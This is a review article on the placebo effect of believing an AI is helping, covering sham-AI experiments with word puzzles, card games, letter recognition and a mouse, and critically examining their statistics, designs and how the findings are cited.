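# The placebo effect of AI assistance in human-computer interaction studies

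## What a placebo effect of AI is and how an experiment can show one

A placebo effect of AI is a change in how people do or rate their work that comes from believing an AI is helping them, not from anything the AI does. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems, look for it with a sham AI, a system that they describe to participants as a working AI but that does nothing. Believing that an AI is helping fairly reliably raises people's expectations of how well they will do. It sometimes also raises their later ratings of how well they did, but it rarely changes their actual performance.

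Telling people that an AI is helping them usually raises their expectations without reliably changing their performance. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), von Felten, Müller and Schöning had 28 people click on targets with an ordinary office mouse and told them in some rounds that an AI was helping to steer the cursor. Average expectations rose from 3.61 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, but neither the participants' later workload ratings nor their speed and accuracy differed reliably between rounds. The word-puzzle experiments in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), by Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, are the usual starting point for the subject and likewise found no significant difference in scores. At least one study, *AI enhances our performance* (2023), is a clear exception, because participants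 with a sham AI did better and responded faster, even after being told to expect to do badly.

### The medical placebo

In medicine, a placebo is a sham treatment, such as a sugar pill with no active ingredient, and the placebo effect is the improvement that comes from believing in it. Schwarz and Büchel (2015), in *Cognition and the Placebo Effect*, describe an asthma trial in which patients on a placebo reported about as much relief as patients on a bronchodilator, a drug that opens the airways. Both groups reported more relief than patients who got nothing, but on physiological measures of breathing, only the patients on the drug did better than the untreated ones.

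The two main accounts of how placebos work are expectation and conditioning. On the expectation account, a patient who believes that a treatment will help then notices, remembers and reports improvement, and in some cases the body responds as well. On the conditioning account, the patient has learned to associate a stimulus with an outcome, and the stimulus alone comes to produce some of the response. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, give the example of drugs that suppress the immune system. If patients repeatedly take such a drug with an inert drink, the drink acquires some of the drug's effect and keeps it even when patients know that the drink is inert, which conscious belief can't easily explain. Some theorists reply that conditioning is also a way of learning to expect something, so the two accounts aren't sharply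 distinct. Research on computer systems has relied mainly on the expectation account because experimenters usually create the effect with a system description, meaning what participants are told about the system before using it.

A nocebo effect is the reverse of a placebo effect: a worse result that comes from expecting harm.

Medical researchers treat the placebo effect partly as a nuisance, since patients' expectations alone can make a new drug look good. A trial therefore gives some patients the drug and others a pill that looks the same, without telling them which they have. Both groups then have similar expectations, and the drug has to produce better results than the placebo. A user study can seldom do this. Kosch and colleagues point out that people often recognise the system in front of them, and the instructions may even tell them it is new. Someone who writes a report with a chatbot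 knows they are using one. Researchers who compare a new AI tool with an old one are therefore also comparing people's expectations of each.

### What has to change, and compared with what

Three outcomes need separate names because a result for one is easily mistaken for a result for another. Performance expectation is a participant's prediction, before the task, of how well they will do. Performance judgment is the participant's own assessment, after the task, of how well they did. Measured performance is what the researchers recorded during the task, such as accuracy or reaction time.

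Von Felten and colleagues count only changes in experience or performance after use as placebo responses, so a raised performance expectation is not enough. Similarly, a patient who takes a sugar pill expecting relief but feels no better has not had a placebo effect. In most experiments, the expectation question is better treated as a check that participants read and believed the system description. A high expectation also does not always lead to a high rating later. Kosch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Michalco and colleagues showed people favourable or unfavourable ratings of a game before they played it. Players who saw favourable ratings judged the game more favourably if it lived up to them, but more harshly if it did not.

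What an experiment can show also depends on which conditions the researchers compare. A placebo study compares a sham system with no system to measure the effect of belief alone. The mouse experiment was one, since the mouse worked identically throughout and only the description changed. A placebo-controlled study compares a working system with a sham one to measure what the system adds to belief. For example, some people might play a game through a working brain-computer interface, which turns brain signals into commands, while others use a dummy that ignores their brain signals. If the two groups do equally well, the working interface has added nothing to their performance beyond the effect of belief. The ordinary user study compares a working system with no system, so it measures the effects of the system and of belief together and cannot show how large either is. When Kosch and colleagues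 searched a large computing library for placebo-controlled studies, they got 420 results and kept 27 relevant papers, only four of which had compared a working system with a sham.

### Designs, effect sizes and demand characteristics

In a between-subjects design, each participant gets one condition, and the researchers compare groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant gets every condition, usually in an order that varies from person to person, and the researchers compare each person's results across conditions. A within-subjects study needs far fewer participants because large differences between people, such as how quickly they work, don't affect the comparison. But every participant learns that the study is comparing conditions.

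The two designs also bring two measures of size. Cohen's d, for separate groups, is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of scores among people:

d = (mean of A − mean of B) / pooled standard deviation

For differences within the same person there is dz, which divides the average change by the spread of the changes:

dz = mean of the differences / standard deviation of the differences

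d and dz can differ a good deal on the same data. In the mouse experiment, expectations averaged 5.57 with a supposedly predictive AI and 3.61 without it, with a standard deviation of a little over one point in each condition. If the conditions are treated as separate groups, d is about 1.7. The dz is only about 1.0, because people differed widely in how far their answers moved between conditions. The question asked how they would do compared with the other configurations, so a high answer for one mouse tended to go with a low answer for another. In many tasks dz is larger than d, because people who do well in one condition tend to do well in the next. A dz from one paper and a d from another should therefore not go into the same ranking.

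Demand characteristics, a persistent concern in this literature, are cues that reveal what the experimenter hopes to find and lead participants to supply it. A participant who hears a researcher read a paragraph about machine learning, does a task, and is then asked how it went may answer favorably without any placebo effect. Ratings are more vulnerable to this than reaction times, though participants who want to please can also try harder. Von Felten and colleagues interviewed their participants at the end, and none suspected a deception, even when asked directly. This suggests the cover story worked, but it is weaker evidence against politeness, because a person can believe the whole description and still want to please. The flat workload ratings are better evidence, since any wish to please did not affect them.

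### Forerunners in games and social media feeds

The first experiments of this kind with AI concerned games. Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, used *Don't Starve*, a survival game that builds a new random map each time. In a within-subjects study, 21 students played it twice for 20 minutes. Before one session they heard that an adaptive AI would fit the game world to their skill, and before the other that the game had a standard AI. The game did not adapt in either session. On a questionnaire about immersion, or deep involvement in a game, the students' scores averaged 119.86 for the supposedly adaptive session and 111.90 for the standard one, which works out to an effect size (dz) of about 0.6.

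Players readily described what they believed the AI had done. Some thought it had put supplies where they needed them, while others thought it had held supplies back or sent more monsters. Eleven found the "adaptive" session harder than the standard one, and ten found it easier. The maps differed by chance, and the players attributed those differences to the AI. The effect on immersion was larger among people who had never heard of adaptive AI, but that group included only five of the 21 players.

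Denisova and Cairns acknowledged that players in this first study may have given answers they thought desirable, and that comparing two sessions may have led them to look for differences. They therefore ran a between-subjects version with 40 new players and told only half of them about the adaptive AI. Immersion was again higher in the group that expected adaptation (124.15 against 116.00, a d of about 0.8). These players also agreed more that the game had matched the challenge to their skills (3.50 against 2.50 out of 5). They rated their own performance only slightly higher (3.35 against 3.15), a difference well within chance. The description therefore changed how absorbing the game felt without clearly changing how well people thought they had played. The researchers relied on questionnaires and did not measure play itself. They also mention that immersion scores may have been higher because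 people trying to work out what the AI was doing thought harder about the game.

Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*, studied the question on social media, where users can't easily check what a setting does. They ran an interview study and an online study with an experimental feed, and found that people were more satisfied when the feed had controls, whether or not the controls worked. The gain was large, roughly one point on a seven-point scale. One control was a slider that was supposed to filter a Twitter feed by popularity, but its sham version shuffled the posts. When the results looked wrong, users often blamed themselves.

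The effect did not hold up at that size. Hsu and colleagues, including Vaccaro, tested the slider again with 762 US adults, who each browsed a feed for 60 seconds. They wanted to know whether expectation caused the effect, so they also tested three other explanations. People might just enjoy clicking things, so one group got a button that only swapped the first two threads. A shuffled feed might be more interesting than a chronological one, so another group got a shuffled feed and no control. Or people might like having a control even if they never touch it, in which case satisfaction should also rise among those who ignored the slider.

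None of these alternatives found much support in the main experiment, but there was also very little effect to explain. The largest difference between any two conditions, 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, was between the working slider and the shuffled feed without a control. Only 64 of the 226 people with a sham slider used it. Those who did felt slightly more in control, and through that slightly more satisfied, as the expectation account predicts. This support is indirect. People chose whether to use the slider, so users and non-users may already have differed, although the analysis adjusted for several likely differences. The researchers also deliberately did not ask about expectations, because asking can strengthen them. Experiments that open with a question about performance expectation may therefore strengthen the expectations they are trying to measure.

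Follow-up experiments were closer to the original, with regular Twitter users reading their own feeds and, in one case, a within-subjects design, but the effect stayed small. Hsu and colleagues think one remaining difference may matter, which is that the original feed showed ten posts at a time, so moving even the sham slider brought up posts that users would not otherwise have seen. If so, the sham slider was useful, and part of the original result was not a placebo effect.

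Offering people control can still affect their ratings in other settings. Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026), in *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, showed everyone the same posts from a fictional platform and offered half of the participants a filter. Those offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform, but those who chose to filter rated the posts as more hostile than similar people without the choice did.

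### Sham cognitive enhancement

The game and feed studies are mostly about people's experience. The closest precedent for directly comparing people's perceived and actual performance is research on sham cognitive enhancers, which are pills, sprays and devices that supposedly improve thinking.

Schwarz and Büchel combined a verbal description with conditioning. They told participants that tones of certain frequencies stimulate or inhibit the brain, then asked them to report the direction of one arrowhead among distracting ones. In the first phase, the researchers adjusted the time allowed without telling participants, so that people succeeded on about 75% of trials with the "improving" tone, 60% with a neutral tone and 45% with the "impairing" one. They then stopped varying the time by tone and tested 36 people under all three, with pay that depended on their scores to motivate them. Accuracy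 and reaction times did not differ reliably between tones, and a further analysis of how much the distracting arrowheads hindered people favoured no effect over an effect by about five to one. Participants nevertheless firmly believed that the improving tone had helped them.

Winkler and Hermann (2019), in *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement*, found the same split between measured and self-rated performance with a nasal spray of sesame oil and a trace of chili extract. Of 75 adults, a third believed the spray was the stimulant modafinil, a third believed it was an allergy drug that would dull them, and a third got no spray. Tests of alertness, working memory and attention before and after showed no effect of the descriptions, but the "modafinil" group rated the change in their performance much better than the "allergy drug" group did (d = 1.16). This effect size compares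 a placebo group with a nocebo group, so it overstates the effect of a positive description alone.

Winkler and Hermann list several experiments in which a placebo did change measured performance. Colagiuri and colleagues, for example, found that people responded faster in the presence of an odour they believed would help them, and slower with one they believed would hinder them. In an experiment by Turi and colleagues with sham brain stimulation, measured performance improved even though expectations and perceived performance did not change.

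## The original word-puzzle experiments

Research on sham pills and sprays had left it unclear whether belief alone can improve measured performance. Kosch and colleagues studied this question for AI in two online experiments in which people unscrambled words. They predicted that describing an adaptive AI to participants would change how well they expected to do, how well they thought they had done and how well they actually did, and would make the work feel less demanding.

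### Experiment I: the same puzzles under three descriptions

The first experiment was between-subjects. Kosch and colleagues recruited 369 people through Prolific, a platform that finds paid participants for online studies, and analysed the results of 255. Each puzzle showed the scrambled letters of an English word, and participants had 45 seconds to click them in the right order. Everyone got the same 20 words, which were three to eight letters long, and the puzzles did not adapt to individual participants.

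Participants read about three versions of the study and then learned which one they would get. In the control version, no assistant adjusted the puzzles. In the error-based version, the puzzles would supposedly get harder after correct answers and easier after a run of wrong ones. In the webcam version, an AI would supposedly read participants' pulse and emotions from their camera picture, work out how stressed they were and choose puzzles to suit. This group could see their camera picture beside an animation of the analysis, but the software recorded nothing from the camera.

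Kosch and colleagues count both adaptive versions as AI, but participants may not have seen the error-based version that way. Its rule, which makes the next puzzle harder after a right answer, is very simple, and only the webcam description mentioned a neural network. This matters because the error-based description had the clearer effect.

Before starting, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they expected to do better than the other groups, and at the end they rated their performance. Asking at both points was a strength of the study. Winkler and Hermann point out that in most earlier placebo studies of cognitive enhancement, researchers did not measure expectations right after trying to change them, but inferred them from later ratings.

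| Description | People | Performance expectation, compared with control | Performance judgment, compared with control | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 84 | – | – | 70.6% |
| Error-based | 93 | higher (p = .001) | higher (p = .022) | 71.1% |
| Webcam AI | 78 | no significant difference (p = .086) | no significant difference (p = .673) | 67.6% |

A p value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the description had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05. By that standard, only the error-based description raised expectations and later judgments. But a non-significant result can mean either that there is no effect or that there isn't enough data to show one. To distinguish these, Kosch and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A factor of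 1 means that they did equally well. For the webcam group's expectations, the factor was 1.2 in favour of no difference, so the experiment did not settle whether the description raised them. For the group's later judgments, it was about 6 in favour of no difference, which is moderate evidence that the webcam description did not affect them. The two adaptive groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = .080), so the experiment doesn't establish that the error-based description worked better.

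Disbelief in the adaptation does not explain the webcam group's weak result. When asked whether the puzzles had adapted well, the webcam group gave an average rating of 4.00 out of 7, the error-based group 4.30, and the control group 3.54. Only the webcam group reported clearly more adaptation to its stress level than the control group did. But people can believe that a system adapts without expecting it to raise their score. They might well expect a lower score if the system makes puzzles harder after each success.

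Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The reported averages and spreads give a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points for each comparison with the control group, or roughly one puzzle in 20. The error-based description is therefore unlikely to have helped people solve more than about one extra puzzle. The webcam group did slightly worse than the control group. Scores on a standard workload questionnaire were almost the same in all three groups, between 64 and 66.

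### Experiment II: the same people with and without the sham AI

Kosch and colleagues suspected that large differences between people had hidden an effect, so they made the second experiment within-subjects. They recruited 100 new people and analysed data from 75. Each person solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it, and half the participants started with the AI. The researchers dropped the error-based description, although it had produced the only significant effects, because they thought a placebo effect might be weaker when people could check the description against their own answers.

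They also changed the puzzles because the groups in Experiment I had barely varied on the shortest and longest words. Every word now had five letters and came from a set that psychologists had already used to study how hard such puzzles are. This partly addresses von Felten and colleagues' suggestion that inconsistent results in this field may come from unvalidated tasks such as word puzzles. Before the AI round, participants solved five extra puzzles that supposedly calibrated the AI.

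This time the webcam description raised both expectations and later judgments of performance (p < .001 for each). Average ratings fell from 4.29 to 2.95 out of 7 after people did the puzzles, but the drop was about the same in both conditions, so ratings remained higher with the sham AI. It is somewhat unclear what the later rating measured, because Kosch and colleagues treat it as a rating of one's own performance in the text but call it the perceived usefulness of the system in a figure caption.

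Participants solved 61.2% of the puzzles with the sham AI and 60.8% without it (p = .882). The Bayes factor was 7.7 in favour of no difference, meaning the observed scores were 7.7 times as probable if the description had no effect as under the alternative. Because the alternative covers a wide range of possible effect sizes, the result is stronger evidence against a sizeable effect than against a very small one. Workload was somewhat higher with the sham AI (71.8 against 66.8), but the difference was not significant (p = .074).

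The experiment was also less sensitive than Kosch and colleagues had planned. They chose their sample size assuming that the difference between a person's two scores would have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but their reported test result implies about 25 points, or 10 puzzles out of 40. The 95% range for the effect of the sham AI therefore runs from about two fewer puzzles to two and a half more.

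### Were people overconfident?

In Experiment II, participants also predicted before each round how many of the 40 puzzles they would solve. They predicted 24.4 on average with the sham AI and 21.1 without it (dz = 0.32). They solved about 24.5 with it and 24.3 without it, so their average prediction was almost exactly right with the sham AI and about three puzzles too low without it.

People expected to solve three more puzzles when they believed an AI was helping them, but on average their predictions were not too high. They underestimated themselves when they thought they were working alone, and the false description happened to cancel that error. With an easier or harder set of words, the same increase could have left their predictions too low or too high. Individual predictions also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about nine puzzles in each condition.

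The experiment also cannot show that the AI description alone caused the gap between the two rounds. Participants knew that only one round had an AI, which may have made them more pessimistic about the other. A group that solved the puzzles without hearing about AI would have shown how much of the gap came from optimism about the AI and how much from pessimism about its absence.

### The argument from correlation

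Although average scores did not change, Kosch and colleagues argue that the more a participant believed in the webcam AI, "the larger the performance gain when solving word puzzles". Their evidence is that people who expected more also solved more. In Experiment I, the correlation between expectation and accuracy was significant in both adaptive groups (.40 in the webcam group and .27 in the error-based group) but not in the control group (.12).

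That contrast is weaker than it looks, because a significant correlation in one group and a non-significant one in another may not differ significantly from each other. Fisher's test compares two correlations directly. It converts each with the inverse hyperbolic tangent (artanh), which makes its sampling error roughly normal, and divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (artanh 0.40 − artanh 0.12) / √(1/(78 − 3) + 1/(84 − 3)) = (0.424 − 0.121) / 0.160 ≈ 1.9

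This gives a p of about .06, just above the usual threshold. The gap is also the largest of the three between groups, and choosing the largest after seeing the data makes a low p value more likely. The webcam and error-based correlations are not close to differing significantly (z of about 0.9).

The test matters because ability alone could easily produce a correlation between expectations and scores. People who are good at word games often know it, so they expect to do well and then do well, whatever anyone tells them about an AI. Kosch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for verbal fluency, but point to their large sample and random assignment. Random assignment protects the comparison of group averages by spreading skilled people evenly across the groups, but skilled people within each group may still expect more and score more.

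If the correlation really was stronger in the webcam group, ability alone would not explain why, but belief in the AI would not be the only other possible explanation. To answer the question, participants had to compare themselves with the other groups, and those in the control group may have thought about the help they weren't getting rather than their own skill. Their answers would then predict their scores less well, even if the webcam description helped nobody.

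Experiment II controls better for differences in ability. For each person, Kosch and colleagues subtracted expected performance without the sham AI from expected performance with it, and did the same for accuracy, so being good at word puzzles in general would not raise either difference. The two differences correlated at .28 (p = .014), meaning that people whose expectations rose more with the sham AI also tended to improve more with it. This is the best evidence in the paper that belief affected performance.

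However, practice could produce the same pattern. Participants gave their expectations before each round, so by the second round they had already solved 40 puzzles. Suppose practice raises everyone's score by four puzzles in the second round, and people notice they are improving and raise their predictions by four as well. The difference between the rounds with and without AI will then be +4 in both expectation and score for participants who have the AI second, and −4 in both for those who have it first. The average effect of the AI is zero, yet the two differences correlate perfectly. Tiredness would produce the same correlation if it lowered both scores and predictions in the second round.

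Alternating the order removes the effect of practice from the average but not from this correlation. That would require calculating the correlation separately for people who had the AI first and people who had it second, or adjusting for order. Kosch and colleagues report neither analysis, so practice may or may not explain the correlation. Order effects could even have hidden part of a real link, since people may have lowered their expectations after a disappointing first round while their scores improved. The large spread in people's score differences suggests that something other than the description changed their scores between rounds. Kosch and colleagues published their data and analysis scripts, so other researchers could check.

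The nearly equal average scores don't show whether higher expectations improved performance either. If the correlation were entirely causal, and if the predicted number of puzzles measures expectation, the average rise of three predicted puzzles should have led participants to solve a little under one more. The observed difference was about 0.2, but the margin of error was more than two puzzles, so the experiment can't distinguish 0.2 from 1. Belief may have helped slightly, but the comparison between conditions, the part of the experiment that can show cause and effect, did not detect it.

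### How Kosch and colleagues interpret the results

Kosch and colleagues identify the placebo effect as participants' belief that they had done better, which persisted after they used the system. They suggest that confirmation bias sustained this belief. Participants would take an easy puzzle that happened to follow a mistake as a sign that the AI was working, and pay less attention to a hard one. Kosch and colleagues favour expectation over conditioning as the explanation because the system was new to participants, so they had no chance to learn an association with it. They also think the lack of an effect on scores fits earlier work. In one study they cite, by Looby and Earleywine, people who expected to receive the stimulant methylphenidate (Ritalin) felt more aroused but did no better on cognitive tests.

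The webcam description had a clear effect only in Experiment II. The paper proposes that more puzzles and more practice gave people a better idea of how the system supposedly worked. A simpler possibility is demand characteristics, which may be stronger when people try both versions. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because both the amount of practice and the design changed.

After Experiment I, people rated the webcam assistant less useful than the error-based one (12.2 against 14.8 on a scale from 4 to 28). The webcam group had not started with higher expectations than the error-based group, so the data fit poorly with Kosch and colleagues' interpretation that high expectations of the webcam AI had led to disappointment.

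Kosch and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They paid participants a fixed amount, with no reward for careful answers, and excluded about 30% for careless answers or lack of engagement. These included 75 people in Experiment I who could not answer three simple multiple-choice questions about the study. The exclusions probably made the effects on ratings look stronger than they would be among ordinary users, since people who ignore a system description can't be influenced by it. Each person took part in only one session, which lasted about 15 minutes in Experiment I and 40 in Experiment II. Ratings had already dropped by the end of the session, and the researchers could not say whether the remaining advantage would fade with longer use or turn into a disadvantage.

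### How others report the paper

People often cite these experiments as showing that belief in AI support makes users perform better. Prolific, which supplied the participants, lists the paper by Kosch and colleagues on its website and says this belief "positively impacts user performance". It gives the sample size as 469, the number recruited for the two experiments, but the analyses covered 330 participants.

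Researchers close to the work have also cited it inconsistently. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (Kloft et al., 2023), which Kosch and Welsch co-wrote, cites the original paper both for the statement that direct effects on behaviour "are yet to be found" and for the claim that sham adaptive AIs "can influence user performance". Its own experiment found slightly faster responses with a sham AI, but that result is separate from the original paper's evidence.

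Someone who reads only the abstract of the original paper could easily conclude, wrongly, that the AI description helped people solve puzzles. Kosch and colleagues write there that expectations were "positively correlated to performance" but do not mention that average scores were the same with and without the sham AI. The paper's conclusion goes further and lists task performance among the things that a system description can affect, although the discussion a few pages earlier reports no direct effect on it.

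Other researchers have cited the paper more carefully. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, report only that people who believed the system was adaptive had higher performance expectations. Von Felten and colleagues report higher ratings before and after the task and no difference in objective performance. Their summary is accurate for the error-based description in Experiment I and the webcam description in Experiment II, but the webcam description in Experiment I did not significantly raise either rating.

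## Later laboratory experiments with sham AI

After the word-puzzle experiments, researchers tested whether belief in AI assistance affected other kinds of behaviour, including risk-taking and split-second decisions. Kosch and Welsch co-wrote three of these studies. A separate group, von Felten and colleagues, ran the mouse experiment.

### Risk-taking in a rigged card game

Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, studied whether people take more risks when they believe a machine is improving their thinking. They gave participants an EEG cap, which records electrical activity from the scalp, and told them it was a brain-computer interface. They said an AI would read the wearer's brain signals and tune inaudible sounds to improve visual processing, but the cap played no sounds. The researchers analysed data from 27 of the 30 participants, who each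 played a card game with and without the supposed augmentation.

The game was a version of the Columbia Card Task, a standard test of risk-taking. Players saw the cards face up for one second, watched them turn over and shuffle too fast to follow, and then turned them over one at a time. Each win card added 10 or 30 points, and a loss card subtracted 250 or 750. Players could stop whenever they liked, so the number of cards they turned over measured how much risk they took. Scores in this game do not measure performance, because the researchers had fixed the results in advance. In 13 of every 20 rounds the loss cards came last, and in the other seven the player was bound to lose.

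Players expected to score 480 points on average with the augmentation and 347 without it, but they did not clearly turn over more cards with it. The estimated difference is about 0.8 extra cards, with a 95% range from 0.4 fewer to 2.0 more. Villa and colleagues dismiss any difference as smaller than one card, but the coefficient they report is only half the difference because they coded the two conditions as 1 and −1.

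Risk-taking did rise among players with high expectations. The more points a player expected to gain from the augmentation, the more extra cards that player tended to turn over with it. Practice can't explain this link as it might in Kosch and colleagues' second experiment, because players gave both predictions before either session. But expectations weren't randomly assigned, and someone eager to play along with the story might both predict a large gain and play more boldly. Adding expectations to the statistical model also didn't improve its fit, and Villa and colleagues kept them in to estimate their effect. Their conclusion that high expectations are necessary for the extra risk-taking is therefore too strong.

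The EEG cap also recorded players' brain responses to each card. One of these, the P300, is a wave that appears roughly 300 milliseconds after an event, and some researchers take it as a sign of how much the event matters to the person. It was smaller with the supposed augmentation, mainly after loss cards, which may mean that players felt less involved in those losses. A second brain response, which earlier research had linked to risk-taking in the same game, did not change. In Villa and colleagues' analysis, the P300 difference after loss cards depended on players' expectations, as risk-taking did. They nevertheless argue that the P300 fell whatever players expected, and that belief therefore had a direct effect.

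The researchers also concluded that players still felt improved after the game, but this result depends on a questionable choice of neutral point. Players rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers tested the averages against 3, although the scale's midpoint is 4. Before the game, players agreed that they would do better with the augmentation, with an average of 4.81, clearly above 4. Afterwards the average was 4.44, which is not clearly above 4 (p of about .18). Players were close to neutral on whether the augmentation had improved their performance (4.11) or their cognitive abilities (3.93). The description clearly raised expectations, but there is little evidence that players felt improved afterwards. The fall from 4.81 to 4.44 could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the belief faded either.

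### A sham AI described as helpful or harmful

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to produce a nocebo effect with a sham AI. In each trial, a letter appeared for a twentieth of a second before a scribble covered it, and participants pressed a key to choose which of two letters it had been. Each person did 200 trials with the sham AI "active" and 200 with it "inactive". When active, it supposedly adjusted the pace of the task to the person's stress, as measured by electrodes on two fingers, but the pace actually varied at random throughout.

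The researchers told 31 participants that the system was reliable and that earlier users had performed better and felt less stressed with it. They told the other 33 that it was unreliable and that earlier users had performed worse and felt more stressed. A reminder of the expected benefit or harm appeared on screen before the active rounds.

The negative description did not make people expect to do worse with the sham AI. Across estimates made before and after the task, participants put their score at 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it (dz = 0.53), with no clear difference between the two descriptions. Kloft and colleagues call the higher estimates with AI an AI performance bias.

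The researchers also describe participants as overconfident, but the people whose performance they analysed got about 180 of 200 right in each condition. Participants were far too pessimistic about both conditions, though slightly less so about the one with the sham AI. When later asked whether the AI had improved their performance, the two groups averaged 3.96 and 4.19 out of 7, close to the neutral score of 4, which the researchers interpreted correctly this time.

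The researchers analysed the performance of 58 people, who did slightly better with the sham AI. Their reaction times averaged 604 milliseconds with it and 611 without it (dz = 0.12), and their accuracy was 90.1% with it and 89.4% without it. Practice had a larger effect on speed, as average reaction time fell from 619 milliseconds in the first half to 596 in the second (dz = 0.39).

The evidence for even this small improvement is weaker than it first appears. Kloft and colleagues analysed about 22,500 individual responses, using a model that let people differ in their average speed but assumed that the sham AI had the same effect on everyone. If its effect varies between people, such a model makes the average look more certain than it is. A simpler test uses one difference score per person:

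t = dz × √n = 0.12 × √58 ≈ 0.9

This corresponds to a p of about .36, and allowing for practice would change it only a little, so the speed difference could easily have arisen by chance in this group. The paper also gives a much larger dz of 0.74, but that comes from reaction times predicted by the paper's model, which leave out much of the real variation between people.

### What the drift-diffusion model adds

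People can usually respond faster by accepting more mistakes, so speed and accuracy are hard to interpret separately. Kloft and colleagues therefore used the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person making a quick choice accumulates noisy evidence and responds once the evidence for one answer reaches a boundary.

The drift rate, v, is how quickly useful evidence builds up. The boundary, a, is the distance between the two stopping points, so a cautious person has a larger a. Non-decision time covers everything else, such as seeing the letter and moving the finger. If the evidence starts halfway between the boundaries and the noise has a standard size of 1, then

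accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−va))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(va / 2)

Some invented values show how the two parameters work together:

| Drift rate (v) | Boundary (a) | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.10 | 90.0% | 0.220 s |
| 2.0 | 1.12 | 90.4% | 0.226 s |
| 2.1 | 1.10 | 91.0% | 0.215 s |
| 2.1 | 1.12 | 91.3% | 0.220 s |

A larger boundary alone makes people slower and more accurate, while a higher drift rate alone makes them faster and more accurate. When both increase, accuracy rises and decision time stays the same.

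Kloft and colleagues report roughly this pattern. They estimate that with the sham AI, evidence built up about 6% faster, the boundary was about 2% wider and non-decision time was about 4% (some 12 milliseconds) shorter. They suggest that participants felt more confident and were better prepared to respond. They had expected a helpful description to make people less cautious, but people became slightly more cautious. The shorter non-decision time accounts for much of the estimated gain in speed, and the researchers warn that stray responses can affect this part of the model.

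The model helps describe how performance changed, but it does not make the change more certain. It also assumes that the sham AI had the same proportional effect on everyone, so its narrow margins of error have the same weakness as those of the simpler analysis.

### Did belief cause the improvement?

Kloft and colleagues argue that demand characteristics can't explain their results, because people improved even after reading that the AI would harm their performance. This assumes that those people thought the researchers wanted them to do badly. But everyone first read that people work more efficiently when a task's difficulty fits their stress level, and that "our team" had built a system to match the two. A participant could reasonably conclude that the team hoped the system would work, whatever its first users had reported.

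After the researchers revealed the deception, 10 of the 64 participants said they had not believed in the AI, and 27 said they had believed in it only partially. Kloft and colleagues report that most of the disbelievers still showed the effect, which they treat as a sign that the effect is robust. This finding also makes the placebo explanation harder to defend, because if disbelievers improved as much as believers, something other than belief may have caused the improvement.

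Participants may have concentrated harder because they thought they were being watched. A message shown only before the active rounds announced that the system would now monitor their behaviour and bodily signals. Someone who doubted that an AI was adjusting the pace might still have believed it was recording them.

The disbelievers' results are not decisive evidence against a placebo effect, however. Some people may have claimed only after hearing about the deception that they had seen through it, and ten people are too few for a useful comparison. The drift-diffusion model can't settle the question either, because it assumes a common effect, which would tend to hide any difference between believers and disbelievers.

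### Failed attempts at a nocebo effect

The negative description may have failed partly because some participants did not take it in. Kloft and colleagues tested this online with 90 people, who read a negative description and then gave their expectations but did no letter task. Of these, 46 had to answer questions about the description correctly before continuing. The other 44 answered the same questions but could continue even if they got them wrong.

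Enforced comprehension lowered expectations without making them negative. Expected performance with the AI averaged 4.59 out of 7 in the group that had to understand the description and 5.11 in the other group. People in the group without enforced comprehension expected about 20 more correct answers out of 200 with the AI than without it. Those in the enforced-comprehension group expected only about three more, which was not a reliable difference. The negative description therefore had some influence once people understood it, but the follow-up had no group with a positive or neutral description, so it couldn't measure the size of that influence.

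Participants' explanations suggest that many relied on their existing beliefs about AI. The most common kind of answer described AI as an assistant that would make the task easier, and one participant reasoned that this AI would improve performance because AI models generally do. People may also find it hard to imagine that a system built to help them reliably worsens their performance.

Because of time constraints, the researchers in the laboratory study tested most of the negative group first and most of the positive group afterwards, instead of assigning people to descriptions at random. This further weakens the comparison between descriptions, because anything else that changed in the meantime could have hidden or created a difference.

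Negative expectations can affect performance with other technology. Halbhuber, Schlenczek and colleagues (2022) had 24 people play a video game with a constant delay of 75 milliseconds while the game displayed delays from 30 to 120 milliseconds. Players were least accurate, and felt least competent and most tense, when the displayed delay was 120 milliseconds. They may already have believed that delay harms their play, and a high displayed delay fits that belief. Kloft and colleagues were trying to overturn a favourable belief about AI, which is probably harder.

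### An ordinary mouse and a mislabelled screen

Von Felten and colleagues used a better-established test of performance than word puzzles. In their mouse experiment, each participant made 675 clicks on targets of various sizes at various distances. One sham AI supposedly used machine learning to correct jerky movements. The other supposedly adjusted the cursor to the person's pulse, blood oxygen and sweat, which a sensor under the left hand appeared to measure.

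Both stories raised expectations by about two points on the seven-point scale, so the more elaborate biosensor story had no clear advantage. Throughput, which combines speed and accuracy, was 5.54 bits per second with the plain mouse and 5.57 and 5.60 with the two sham AIs. Error rates were between 8% and 9% in every condition. Unlike in the word-puzzle experiments, people who expected to do better did not perform better. The correlations between expectation and throughput ranged from −.22 to .02, and none was significant.

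Participants' later ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly between conditions either. On a scale from 0 to 100, usability averaged 83 for the plain mouse and for the simpler sham AI, but 73 for the biosensor version. The difference was significant in one test (p = .02) but not in a second test that suited the data better (p = .10). The biosensor story may have annoyed people, perhaps because they had to keep one hand on a sensor, but the evidence is too weak to call the lower rating a nocebo effect.

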